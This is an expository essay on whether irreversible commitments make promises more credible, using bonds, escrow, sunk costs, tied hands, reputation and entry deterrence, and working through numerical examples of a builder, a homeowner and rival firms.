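# Whether irreversible commitments make promises more credible: evidence from bonding, escrow and sunk costs

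## What it means for a promise to be costly to reverse

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that other people expect the speaker to carry out. Credibility matters when one party has to act before finding out whether the other will keep their word, as lenders, employers and allied governments often must. One old way to create that expectation is to arrange in advance to lose something if you break the promise. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) describes how Greek belligerents in the Peloponnesian Wars who did not trust each other's oaths exchanged hostages, whom the other side would kill if the agreement broke down.

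A builder, for example, agrees to finish a house by the end of October for a fixed price. The owner has to give notice on her flat and pay for the foundations long before she can tell whether he will finish, and she knows he may be offered a better job. Suppose that dropping her house for another job would leave him $15,000 better off. To reassure her, he posts a bond, which is money or another asset that he forfeits if he breaks the promise. A third party holds $20,000 of his money in escrow, returns it when he finishes the house, and otherwise pays it to the owner.

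The credibility of the builder's promise is how likely an informed observer thinks he is to keep it. Its reversal cost is what he loses by breaking or withdrawing it, compared with keeping it. That cost may already include a lawsuit and a damaged reputation. The bond adds $20,000, which is more than the rival job is worth to him, so an owner who knows both figures has reason to expect him back at work in the morning.

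The word "informed" matters in that definition. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its future AI systems, Patell and Guest (2026) call a commitment credible when adversaries believe the state will uphold it. They add that game theorists also require this belief to rest on the fact that upholding the commitment will be the rational choice when the time comes. An owner who judges a builder by his manner may be wrong about whether he has a reason to finish the job.

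Much of the theory developed around threats. Slantchev (2014), a set of lecture notes, treats threats and promises as the same kind of conditional move. A threat is a pledge to impose costs if the other side acts against the speaker's wishes, and a promise is a pledge to provide benefits if it complies. Both are open to doubt because carrying them out may be against the speaker's interest when the time comes. Applying evidence about threats of war to builders still requires some care.

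### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that reversal costs make promises credible has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that the harder a promise is to reverse, the more credible it is. The weak form is that promisors are less likely to break a promise if doing so reliably brings them a large enough loss.

The strong form implies that any increase in irreversibility makes a promise more credible, whatever the promiser cannot reverse. The weak form sets a threshold that depends on what the promiser would gain from breach, and it adds a condition about enforcement. If the builder thinks there is only a 70 percent chance that the escrow agent will hand his money to the owner, his expected loss is $14,000, and the rival job looks better again.

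A Norse myth, retold by the economist David Friedman in *The Hostage Problem*, shows that the threat of a permanent loss may not be enough to make someone keep a promise. The gods want to put a fetter on the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he cannot break it. Fenrir doubts them and asks for the god Tyr's right hand as a hostage, which he will bite off if they cheat. The loss of a hand is permanent, but the gods leave him bound anyway because, as Friedman explains, they want him bound more than Fenrir realized. Fenrir accepts the promise because of the hostage, but the hostage is too small a loss to make the gods keep it. It may also matter that Tyr alone loses a hand while all the gods gain, since the loss from breaking a promise deters only to the extent that it falls on whoever decides whether to break it.

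### Four kinds of cost

The usual terms come from the study of international crises. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can tie their hands, by creating penalties that domestic audiences will impose if they fail to follow through, or sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilizing troops.

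In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), the political scientist Kai Quek observed that sunk costs and tied-hands costs differ both in timing and in whether they depend on the signaler's later conduct. A signaler incurs a sunk cost now, whatever they do later, but incurs a tied-hands cost later and only if they renege. Because timing and dependence on conduct can vary separately, there should be two more kinds of cost. Quek called these reducible costs, which the signaler incurs now and recovers by keeping the promise, and installment costs, which the signaler will incur over time whether or not they keep the promise.

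All four are open to the builder. In the table each arrangement involves the same $20,000, leaving interest aside.

| Arrangement | Kind of cost | When he pays | Net cost if he finishes | Net cost if he walks away | Added reversal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable deposit | Reducible | Now | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Penalty clause | Tied-hands | Later | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Sunk investment: an advertising campaign | Sunk | Now | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
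| Running expense: rent on a yard, under a lease he cannot cancel | Installment | Later | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 |

The deposit and the penalty clause both make walking away $20,000 worse than finishing. The advertising and the rent cost the builder the same amount whether he finishes or walks away, so they don't affect his choice. They can influence the owner only through what she infers from his willingness to spend the money.

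The deposit is more secure for the owner than a penalty clause of the same amount, because the builder has already handed over the money. Under a penalty clause, the owner has to claim it, perhaps in court, and perhaps from a builder who has gone bankrupt. Patell and Guest draw a similar contrast between states that stake their reputation and states that might place assets in escrow: reputational costs require an audience that is willing and still able to punish the breach, while forfeited assets do not. But a deposit requires the builder to find the cash now and trust whoever holds it.

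The lease belongs in its row only if the builder cannot escape it. If walking off the job let him stop paying rent, breach would save him money, and the lease would lower his reversal cost. Similarly, Quek notes that where the signaler might stop paying, installment costs bring their own commitment problem and may need a tied-hands cost to support them.

Sunk and reducible costs are easy to confuse. Suppose the builder spends $20,000 on roof timbers cut for this house and useless for any other. He can't recover the money, but the purchase lowers the remaining cost of finishing the house by $20,000 without changing the cost of walking away. Quek counts such prepayment as a reducible cost, and gives the example of a person who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. An outlay is purely sunk only when it doesn't change the cost of keeping the promise, and Quek thinks such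 cases are rare in international politics. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep an installment cost. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilizing an army both sinks costs, because the state must pay for it whether or not war comes, and ties hands, because it raises the chance of winning if war does come.

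Policy writing does not always distinguish these categories. In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will incur a cost "if they back down". It then listed sunk costs among them, although a sender incurs those whether or not they back down. The difference matters somewhat in practice, because when Quek surveyed American adults about hypothetical threats of war, reducible costs were the only kind that raised credibility even when they were low.

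### What a cost can do for a promise

The sociologist Werner Raub (2004), who calls any pledged asset a "hostage", distinguished three functions of a bond. It can bind the promiser by making breaking the promise less attractive, signal the promiser's type (the hidden motives or abilities that observers try to infer), and compensate the other side if the promise fails.

A builder's bond held in escrow may both give the builder a reason to finish and compensate the owner if the house is left unfinished. If the escrow agent had to give a forfeited bond to charity, the builder would have the same reason to finish, but the owner of a half-built house would receive nothing.

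A later survey, Raub (2009), *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives two examples from the labor market. An employer wants to pay for a new employee's training but fears that the employee will then leave for a better offer. The employee can sign a clause to repay part of the training costs if he quits early, which binds him and compensates the employer. Or he can buy a house near the job, which binds him because moving again would be expensive, but is worth almost nothing to the employer if he leaves. Buying the house may still reveal whether he expects an outside offer, because settling down weakens his bargaining position with the other firm if he expects one and gives up little if he doesn't. In Raub's model, a hostage can reveal type only if the costs of posting it are lower for those who post than for those who decline.

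A signal about type is informative only as long as the type stays the same, whereas a bond can remain binding after the type changes. If the builder sells his firm, the owner can learn little about the new proprietor from advertising that once suggested a solid business, but a bond that stays in force gives the new proprietor the same reason to finish. Patell and Guest call the signal's loss of value the type shift problem and think it is acute for governments, whose personnel and aims both change. They also point out that a sunk cost reveals nothing if people who intend to break the promise would pay it just as readily, which is likely when those people gain the most from being believed.

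Binding and compensation can even work against each other. *Compensation and Incentives to Breach*, a working paper from the Free University of Berlin, describes a trust-game experiment in which the second player could abandon the first for another transaction. The experiment elicited the price at which the second player would leave. That price was lower with contractual remedies than without them, so second players were readier to leave, and under compensatory damages the first players anticipated this. One possible reading is that people feel freer to leave when they know the other side will be compensated. The experiment does not refute the weak claim, which concerns losses large enough to outweigh the gain, but it does suggest that a payment on breach can weaken people's other reasons for keeping their word.

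Political scientists long failed to distinguish binding from revealing when they discussed credibility. Lisa Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment, which she associates with tied hands, and signaling, which she associates with sunk costs. A single arrangement, such as Raub's bonds, can do both.

### Three things that "irreversible" can describe

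When people call a commitment irreversible, they may mean that the spending, the promise or the action can't be undone, and what the promisor loses by breaking the commitment differs in each case.

Irreversible spending is money that the promiser cannot get back. As the table shows, it raises the cost of breach only if it makes the promise cheaper to keep, as with the roof timbers.

An irreversible promise is one that the promiser has no right to withdraw or amend. A builder whose contract lets him cancel on a month's notice can leave without breaking his word. Deleting that clause removes this option, but he can still break the contract. How much he loses by doing so depends on the bond, the courts and his reputation. If none of these has any force, he loses no more by breaking a promise he has declared irrevocable than by breaking any other.

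An irreversible action removes the option of breach. Reiter uses "tied hands" broadly to cover both this case and very high costs, and cites Odysseus, who had himself bound to the mast so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Patell and Guest call steps "foreclosure guarantees" if they make it difficult or impossible for a state to do what it has promised not to do. If such a step works, the size of the gain from breach no longer matters. These steps seem to suit promises not to do something better than promises to do something. A builder who promises a homeowner never to build on the plot next door can make that nearly certain by giving her the plot, but no comparable step will guarantee that he finishes her roof. The other side must also be able to see that breach is no longer possible. Patell and Guest regard this as a severe obstacle for AI systems, since a rival would need to know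 both what the declared systems can do and that no undeclared ones exist.

The strong claim therefore holds best for irreversible actions that others can verify and has the least support where only the spending is irreversible.

### Promises kept, believed and made

Making a promise costlier to reverse can change how often people keep it, how much others believe it, and whether anyone is willing to make it. Different kinds of evidence are relevant to different outcomes.

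Survey experiments measure belief. Quek asked respondents to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely a fictional country was to carry out a threat. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, presented hypothetical signals to members of the Israeli Knesset and found that both tied hands and sunk costs shaped their assessments of resolve. Neither study included a promise that anyone could later keep or break. Laboratory games played for real money can record who posts a bond, who trusts the person who posted it and who then honors that trust, although the stakes are usually small. Field trials in which people stake money on their own goals record who accepts the offer and who reaches the goal, but often don't require anyone else to believe the promise.

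Records of contracts and treaties cover promises with real stakes, but only those that somebody chose to make. Reiter argues that states mostly avoid binding themselves because they want to remain free to stay out of the wrong war. If he is right, binding commitments might work very well but be of little use to governments, because governments would decline to make them. Raub similarly argues from theory that people are deterred from posting a very large bond if they could lose it through bad luck without breaking the promise. He observes that repayment clauses in employment contracts typically cover only some of the training costs.

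Builders who post bonds are also hard to compare with those who don't, because they choose whether to post one. Builders who expect to finish risk less by posting a bond than builders who expect trouble, so they should be more willing to do it. If bonded builders nearly always finish, an owner cannot tell from that alone whether the bonds kept them working or whether unreliable builders never applied.

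## The theory of bonds and escrow

The economist Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a company needs its legal "right" to be sued to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other side wants some recourse if things go wrong. Being open to a lawsuit gives the company the power to make a promise. A bond gives the person who posts it a similar power through a private arrangement.

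Schelling's most extreme case is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but once free he would have no reason to keep quiet, and both of them know it. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has never done such a thing, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The secret then serves as a bond, because the kidnapper can reveal it if the prisoner talks.

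Raub models this kind of problem as a game between two players. The trustor decides whether to rely on the trustee, who then either honors or abuses that trust. Both do better when the trustee honors trust than when the trustor stays away, but the trustee does best by abusing it. A trustor who foresees this stays away, and both lose out. Raub then lets the trustee post a hostage before the trustor decides. If the trustee would lose more by forfeiting the hostage than he would gain by abusing trust, he will honor trust. The trustor can work this out and rely on him, so the trustee has a reason to post the hostage voluntarily.

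In this simple game, the trustee always loses the hostage if he abuses trust and never loses it otherwise. But a builder who posts a bond with a homeowner might keep it after doing bad work or lose it after doing good work.

### How large the bond has to be

Suppose a builder gains g by breaking his promise rather than keeping it. He has posted a bond B and has a reputation worth R to him. If he breaks the promise, he loses both with probability q. If he keeps it, he could still lose both through wrongful forfeiture, with probability e.

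Breaking the promise therefore gives him g − q(B + R) on average, and keeping it gives him −e(B + R). Keeping it pays at least as well if

(q − e)(B + R) ≥ g.

This incentive condition assumes that the builder cares only about his average gain or loss, and that he loses his bond and his reputation together. If breach always led to forfeiture, honest builders never lost their bonds, and reputation had no value, the condition would reduce to B ≥ g, which is essentially the condition in Raub's simple game.

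In a bigger contract than the one in the earlier example, the builder would gain $100,000 by leaving for another job. The chance that he forfeits the bond if he leaves is 0.55, the chance that he forfeits it wrongly is 0.05, and his reputation is worth $20,000. The condition becomes 0.5 × (B + $20,000) ≥ $100,000, so the bond has to be at least $180,000. This is much more than he would gain by leaving, because he would keep the bond nearly half the time if he left.

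This costs an honest builder money even though he never intends to leave. If the escrow agent holds his 180 for two years without interest, and he could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere, he loses 18. He loses it whether he finishes or walks away, so it doesn't affect the incentive condition. He also has a 5 percent chance of losing 200 in bond and reputation through no fault of his own, which costs him 10 on average. Making his promise credible therefore costs him 28 on average, and he will turn the contract down if it is worth less than that to him.

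The table shows how the smallest sufficient bond and the honest builder's cost change with the quality of enforcement when the gain from breach, the reputation and the interest rate stay the same.

| Situation | q | e | Smallest sufficient bond | Average cost to an honest builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.55 | 0.05 | 180 | 28 |
| Breach is easier to prove | 0.85 | 0.05 | 105 | 17 |
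| Breach is harder to prove | 0.30 | 0.05 | 380 | 58 |
| The holder often claims breach falsely | 0.80 | 0.55 | 380 | 258 |
| The agent decides by tossing a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | Not applicable |

The bond deters the builder from breaching only to the extent that q, his chance of losing it if he breaches, exceeds e, his chance of losing it if he finishes the house. A holder who declares a breach at every opportunity will catch more real breaches, but an honest builder has little to gain from finishing if he will probably lose his bond anyway. When q and e are equal, no bond is large enough to deter a breach. This is a problem for the strong claim that a promise becomes more credible the harder it is to reverse, since a builder could hand over everything he owns and still have no reason to finish.

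Suppose the builder has only 120 to post. With his reputation he has 140 at stake, and half of that is 70, less than the 100 he would gain by leaving. At these odds, no bond he can afford will make his promise credible to an owner who knows the figures. A less calculating owner might trust him anyway. Raub suggests that even a hostage of little value could have some effect, because people may see the offer as a kindness they want to return, and the person who posted it may want to act consistently.

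### Reputation as a bond nobody posts

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, gave the standard explanation of where the 20 for reputation comes from. They imagined a market without courts, in which customers can't judge a product's quality until they have bought it. Customers tell one another everything, so a firm that sells bad goods as good ones loses all its future sales of anything that buyers can't check in advance.

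The threat of losing customers is not enough to keep firms honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products. An honest firm then earns no more than it could in some other business, so it loses nothing if its customers leave, and it cheats. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality.

Firms stay honest only if the price includes a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to protection money. The premiums a firm expects from future sales must be worth more today than what it could gain by cheating once. The size of the premium needed depends on the interest rate. At 5 percent per period, a firm in their model stays honest as long as its profit from one period of cheating is less than 21 times its profit from an honest period. By the same reasoning, if a builder's good name earns him an extra $1 a year indefinitely, it is worth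 $20 at 5 percent interest.

The premium ought to attract new firms until nobody makes extra profit. Firms can't compete by cutting the price, because customers know that a firm charging less would have a reason to cheat. Klein and Leffler argue that firms instead spend money on things that are useless without their good name, such as a logo or an expensive sign. These assets lose their value if customers leave, and Klein and Leffler compare them to collateral.

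Unlike a posted bond, a reputation doesn't require a cash deposit or an agent to hold the money. It can also support promises that no court could enforce. Klein and Leffler give the example of a hamburger's taste, which customers can judge for themselves.

But a reputation is valuable only to a firm that expects to make more sales. If everyone knows when a firm will make its last sale, it will cheat on that sale, whatever the premium. Customers will then pay only for minimum quality in the last period, so the firm has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler think reputation can still work if customers know that the firm will close someday but not when. A builder who has announced his retirement would have to post a larger bond to make up for his lost reputation, 200 instead of 180 in the example.

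Reputation also works better for some goods than for others. In Klein and Leffler's model, the premium has to be higher if customers share information less well. Home buyers probably do share it less well, since most people rarely buy a house. MacLeod, reviewing research on incomplete contracts, finds that the efficiency of the repeat-purchase mechanism depends heavily on what is being exchanged, and that performance pay and better law could often do more.

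### What the hostage should be worth to its holder

If the only aim is to keep the promiser honest, a good hostage is worth a lot to the person who gives it and little to the person who holds it. Its value to the holder doesn't deter the giver from breaking his promise, and it gives the holder a reason to keep the hostage even if the giver has done everything he promised. The house that Raub's employee buys near his job meets this standard well, because the employer can't take it.

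Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, reworked his 1983 article "Credible Commitments", which applied the idea of hostages to trade between firms. He thought economists and lawyers had neglected such arrangements because they assumed courts enforce promises knowledgeably and cheaply. He noted that one could argue for hostages with a negative value to the holder, such as ugly princesses, but his main model gives the best result when the holder values the hostage fully.

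In that model, a buyer wants a supplier to invest in equipment that is useful only for her product. As an illustration, with numbers that are not Williamson's, the equipment costs 12 and has no resale value, and the product then costs another 20 to make. The buyer places her order before she knows what the product will be worth to her, with any value from 0 to 100 equally likely. She can cancel once she finds out.

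If the supplier gets paid only when the buyer goes ahead, he has to charge 40 to break even. She goes ahead 60 percent of the time, so his margin of 20 earns him 12 on average, which just covers the equipment. But at that price she also cancels when the product is worth 30 to her, although it would cost only 20 to make.

Now suppose she posts a hostage of 12, which the supplier receives if she cancels. He can lower his price to 32 and still break even. Since canceling costs her 12, she now goes ahead whenever the product is worth at least 20 to her, as a single firm that owned both businesses would. Her average gain rises from 18 to 20.

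If she lost the hostage but the supplier got nothing from it, he would have to charge about 36, and her average gain would be about 17, less than if she posted no hostage.

The two recommendations fit different situations. In Williamson's model, nobody can dispute whether the buyer canceled, so the supplier can't seize the hostage on a pretext. The buyer also often cancels for a good reason, because she has no use for the product, and destroying something valuable each time would be wasteful. Raub similarly finds that when things are likely to go wrong through no one's fault, the trustor will trust only if the hostage offers her some compensation. He adds that in experiments, including one he ran with Gideon Keren, compensation strongly affected trust and cooperation. But when people can dispute whether a promise was broken, it is safer if the accuser doesn't profit from the accusation.

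### How bonds fail

#### Nobody can verify the promise

Someone has to be able to tell whether the promiser kept his word. Schelling notes that this is difficult when a voter sells his vote in a secret ballot, an employee agrees not to steal from inventory, or a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible".

The parties can tie the reward or penalty to something they can observe in place of the conduct itself. The vote buyer can pay only if his candidate wins, and the employer can treat stock losses above a set limit as evidence of theft. But stock can go missing when nobody has stolen it, and a careful thief can stay below the limit. Such substitutes therefore raise the chance of wrongful forfeiture and lower the chance of catching a breach, and both changes increase the bond required.

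Even a promise that a court could check may be unenforceable in practice. Rogerson (1981) pointed out that litigation can cost too much relative to the value of performance, and that it is also costly to draft a contract that adequately describes the required actions. Using an escrow agent may be cheaper than going to court, but the agent also needs conditions that he can check. He can check whether a house has a roof by the end of October more easily than whether the builder took enough care.

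#### The holder has the wrong incentives

An owner who receives the forfeited bond can gain 180 by declaring that the builder broke his promise, and she could find a fault in almost any house. Raub, following Williamson, calls this the expropriation hazard. Builders who expect owners to do this will refuse to post a bond or charge more to cover the risk.

The usual solution is for a third party, the escrow agent, to hold the money and decide who gets it. This works only if the agent is independent of the owner and has its own reasons to judge fairly, such as fees from future clients on both sides. If the dispute is about the quality of the house, the agent must also know something about building.

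A bond can also fail if its holder doesn't want to carry out the penalty. Friedman tells the story of John Marshal, who gave his second son, William, to King Stephen of England as a hostage for an agreement and then used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill William, who eventually returned to his family.

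Friedman argues that Stephen, like Fenrir, overestimated how much the hostage mattered to the other side. But John also had a good chance of getting his son back after breaking the agreement, so both B and q were too low to satisfy the incentive condition. Money is a better hostage than a child in this respect, because an escrow agent has no scruples about paying out 180.

#### The parties renegotiate

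A bond also loses its force if the people involved can agree to cancel it. Schelling gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $18,000 would now leave him worse off than not buying the house, so the seller has to accept his price or lose the sale.

But the seller can instead offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise. Since the third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, he should accept. Schelling argues more generally that a contractual penalty usually only moves money from one person to another. If everyone who has a claim to the money can join the negotiation, they can undo the commitment.

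Promises have the same weakness. Suppose the agent will give the builder's 180 to charity if he forfeits it, so the owner has no reason to accuse him falsely. The builder leaves for the other job and offers the owner 60 to tell the agent that he finished. Refusing won't get her house finished or bring her any money, so she may well accept. The builder gains 100 by leaving and pays her only 60, so the bond doesn't stop him.

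The offer wouldn't work if the bond went to the owner. She would have a 55 percent chance of receiving 180, which is worth 99 to her, and would be unlikely to settle for much less. So paying the bond to the owner makes her harder to buy off, but also makes her more likely to accuse the builder falsely. Who should receive the bond depends on which risk is greater and whether the agent can check her claim.

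Schelling suggests ways to prevent renegotiation. The promiser can make the same bet with so many people that it would cost too much to bring them together. Or he can use an institution whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating, and would therefore lose more than it could gain by making an exception. Both arrangements have a drawback if circumstances change. For example, an owner who falls ill and no longer wants the house would like to be able to release the builder.

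#### The promiser doesn't have enough to lose

The builder with only 120 would not become more credible by signing a contract with a penalty of 180, because no court can collect money he doesn't have. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and the economist Steven Shavell made the judgment-proof problem a standard topic in the economics of liability. People whose assets are smaller than the harm they might have to pay for have too little reason to avoid causing it. Schelling similarly observes that in a country that doesn't imprison debtors, a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to strike a bargain that would have benefited both sides.

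A bond doesn't solve this problem, but the owner at least finds out before she gives notice on her flat that the builder can't raise 180.

Better inspection could make the builder credible without more money, but the chance of catching a breach would have to rise from 0.55 to about 0.76. It may be easier to reduce what he can gain by leaving. If the owner divides the work and the payments into stages so that the builder can never gain more than 70 by leaving, his bond of 120 is enough.

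Schelling recommends dividing promises into small steps even when nobody posts a bond. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, each may be tempted to cheat if the other pays first. If they alternate small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. But some promises can't be divided, such as a promise never to reveal a secret, which can be broken completely in a minute.

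#### Courts refuse to enforce the penalty

Courts in the United States and other common-law countries don't enforce every penalty that the parties agree on. An American contract can generally fix the damages for a breach in advance if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Courts treat an unreasonably large sum as a penalty and refuse to enforce it. English courts are more permissive and refuse only if the sum is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in performance.

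The incentive condition depends on what the builder would gain by leaving, while the American rule depends on what the owner would lose. If his departure would cost her 70 and a court reduced the 180 to that amount, he would have 90 at stake, including his reputation. Half of that is 45, far below the 100 he would gain.

There is an economic argument for letting a builder abandon a job. If he gains 100 by leaving and pays the homeowner 70 to cover her loss, he is better off and she is no worse off. But this assumes that a court can measure her loss and that she receives the money. She may have trouble proving how much harm she suffered by living in a half-built house over the winter.

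Escrow may help because the owner no longer has to sue for the money, but it doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, since the builder may be able to sue to recover the money. Schelling likewise notes that his house buyer's tactic depends on whether the law enforces bets.

### Who is willing to post a bond

Besides giving the builder a reason to finish, the bond can discourage some builders from applying. Suppose finishing the house is worth 40 to an honest builder. Posting the bond of 180 costs him 28 on average, so he still expects to gain 12 and takes the contract.

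An insincere builder, who would lose money by finishing the house, plans to collect an advance of 60 and disappear. Without a bond, he has a 55 percent chance of losing only his reputation, which is worth 20 to him, so he expects to gain 49. Posting a bond of 180 raises the possible loss to 200 and costs him 18 in interest, so he expects to lose 68 and doesn't apply.

Any bond above about 75 would keep him away. The builder with only 120 could therefore show that he isn't planning to run off with the advance, but not that he would turn down a better job. Whether his bond is large enough depends on which of these worries the owner.

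A bond is much less useful for telling an honest builder from one who would make a good profit by finishing but may be tempted to leave. Both are willing to post 180, and both then finish. Raub calls this a pooling equilibrium, in which the trustor learns nothing about the trustee's type but can still trust him because the hostage deters him from breaking the promise. If the bond is too small to deter the tempted builder, he is even more willing to post it than the honest one, because he can finish on the same terms but also has the option to leave. This helps explain Raub's result that a hostage can reveal type only if it costs the unreliable trustee more to post. In his model, unlike the case of the insincere builder, both types gain equally from keeping the promise.

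The cost of posting a bond may also depend on wealth. If an honest builder has to borrow the 180 at 20 percent a year, two years' simple interest costs him 72, and the risk of wrongful forfeiture adds 10. The contract is worth only 40 to him, so he declines it. A rich builder who plans to take the advance and disappear can fund the bond from savings. If the chance of losing it were only 20 percent, he would expect to lose 40 in bond and reputation and 18 in forgone interest, slightly less than his advance of 60, so he posts the bond and the owner hires him.

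The bond selects for access to cheap credit instead of sincerity when promisers differ more in the cost of tying up the money than in the chance of losing it. A larger bond would keep out the rich cheat but make it even harder for the poor builder to apply. Improving the inspection until the chance of forfeiture is back at 55 percent would deter the cheat without requiring anyone to post more money, but the poor builder would still need a cheaper loan or a smaller bond.

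## The theory of sunk costs and irreversible investment

A builder who has no bond to post might try to convince the owner that he will finish the house by spending money he can't get back. Suppose he spends $50,000 on advertising his firm. Finishing the house would then cost him $30,000 in wages and materials and bring a final payment of $10,000. He would lose $70,000 in total if he finished but only $50,000 if he walked away, so he walks away.

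The 50 is a sunk cost, so its size makes no difference. Finishing would make him 20 worse off than leaving, whether he had spent 5 or 500 on the campaign.

Now suppose he spends the 50 on wall and roof sections that fit only this house, which cuts the cost of finishing from 30 to 5. He loses 45 if he finishes and 50 if he leaves, so he finishes. As before, he can't recover the 50, but he stays because the remaining work now costs 25 less.

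He wouldn't buy the sections just to lose 45, but he might if the owner promised him an advance of 60 once they were in her yard, because he would then earn 15 overall. If she paid the same advance because the advertising had impressed her, he would take the money and leave.

The sections make finishing worth only 5 more to him than leaving, so he would still leave for a rival job worth 6 to him. To judge how far she can rely on him, an owner should therefore ask how much his spending lowered the cost of finishing the job, not how much he spent.

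### Capacity that keeps rivals out

Economists have studied the same problem in firms that want to keep competitors out of a market. If a rival enters, an established firm can threaten to produce so much that prices fall, but once the rival has entered, low prices would hurt both firms. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1979; published as a journal article in 1980) shows how the established firm can make the threat credible by building capacity in advance. Before the firm builds a factory, the cost of each unit includes capacity as well as running costs, but afterwards only the running costs affect how much it wants to produce.

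To illustrate with numbers that are not Dixit's, suppose the price of a product starts at $120 and falls by $1 for every unit the two firms sell. Each unit requires $30 of capacity and $30 of running costs, and the rival must also pay $250 to set up. If neither firm has built anything, each does best by selling 20 units, at a price of $80. The rival earns $400 before its set-up cost, so it enters.

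But suppose the established firm already has capacity for 30 units and can't resell it. It would then keep all 30 in use even if the rival entered, because cutting a unit would save only $30. The rival could earn at most $225, by selling 15 units at $75. That wouldn't cover its set-up cost, so it would stay out.

If the established firm could return its capacity for a full refund, cutting output by one unit would save it $60, so it would cut back to 20 units after the rival arrived. The rival would foresee this and enter. Irreversibility deters the rival because it makes high output cheap to maintain, just as the wall and roof sections made the house cheap to finish.

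Capacity that the firm wouldn't use after a rival enters doesn't deter entry. Suppose the rival's set-up cost is only $80, and the established firm builds capacity for 50 units to deter it. If the firm used all 50, the rival would earn only $25 before set-up costs. But after entry the firm would do best to produce 40, because further sales would lower the price too much. The rival would then sell 10 units and earn $100 before set-up costs, so it enters. Spence (1977) had argued that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. According to lecture notes from the Athens University of Economics and Business, *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit objected that Spence's result depended on a threat the firm would have no reason to carry out.

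The objection depends on how the firms compete after entry. In *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry*, Allen, Deneckere, Faith and colleagues (2000) modeled firms that first build capacity and then compete on price. They found that an established firm may hold idle capacity when it deters entry.

Some investments weaken a threat. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the example of advertising that enlarges the whole market. An established firm that wants to deter entry should do less of this advertising than it otherwise would, because a larger market attracts rivals.

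How much a firm would lose by leaving also matters. Caruana and Einav (2008), in *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment*, credit Kenneth Judd with pointing out that a firm can keep rivals out by filling a market with its own products only if withdrawing them would be expensive. They also describe how Boeing and Airbus both committed resources to developing a very large airliner, before Boeing backed out and Airbus launched the A380. The new plane would have competed most closely with Boeing's own 747, so Boeing had more to gain than Airbus from dropping it, whatever it had already spent.

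### Spending as evidence of sincerity

The owner might still learn from the builder's advertising campaign whether the builder is sincere, even though the campaign can't give him a reason to finish. Suppose that winning the contract is worth 80 to a sincere builder and 40 to an insincere one, and that the owner hires only builders who have visibly spent 50. The sincere builder would gain 30 by spending the money and the insincere one would lose 10, so only the sincere builder spends it. Any required amount between 40 and 80 would separate them, and the sincere builder would prefer one just above 40.

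Now suppose the insincere builder finds a way to betray the owner later, which makes the contract worth 100 to him. By spending 50 he gains 50, more than the sincere builder does, and the owner can no longer tell them apart. A more expensive campaign won't help her, because the sincere builder drops out once the cost exceeds 80. Between 80 and 100, only the insincere builder is willing to pay, so spending that much is evidence of bad faith. This counts against the strong claim that a promise is more credible the harder it is to reverse, at least if only the spending is irreversible.

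A bond would work better in this case. If the insincere builder were sure to forfeit a bond of 70 by betraying the owner, he would gain 30 from betrayal and 40 from keeping his promise, so he would keep it. The sincere builder would get his 70 back.

A signal's cost also has to be large for whoever pays it. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises and the Price of Peace*, discusses US defense secretary Robert McNamara's claim that it was absurd to think the United States would spend $2 billion strengthening a nuclear deterrent it had decided never to use. The political scientist Robert Jervis objected that the money was already sunk and was small for such a rich country. Slantchev agrees that sunk spending can't give a state a reason to carry out a threat. He adds that it could still reveal resolve if it were large relative to the country's wealth, but that some countries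 may be too rich to signal this way.

### Sunk costs and tied hands in a crisis

Fearon's 1997 model compares the two ways of making a threat credible in the same setting. A leader wants to deter a rival state from, say, attacking an ally, but the rival doesn't know how much she cares about the ally. The leader sends a signal, and the rival decides whether to challenge her. If it does, she fights or gives way. In one version she signals by sinking costs at the outset, and in the other she ties her hands by creating audience costs, the domestic penalties for giving way.

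Suppose that fighting would leave a leader 20 worse off than giving way. If she spends 50 on a military parade, that money is gone whether or not she fights, so fighting is still 20 worse and she gives way when challenged. If she instead vows publicly to fight, and breaking the vow would leave her 25 worse off, fighting becomes 5 better than giving way, so she fights.

Fearon found that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never spend money or create audience costs and then give way when challenged. When costs are sunk, resolved leaders spend so much that it isn't worthwhile for a leader who would give way to copy them, just as the insincere builder won't pay 50 for a contract worth 40. Slantchev explains that when leaders tie their hands, resolved leaders can make the penalty for giving way as high as they like, because they expect the rival to submit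 and so don't expect to incur it. An unresolved leader would incur the penalty, so she would lose too much by matching it.

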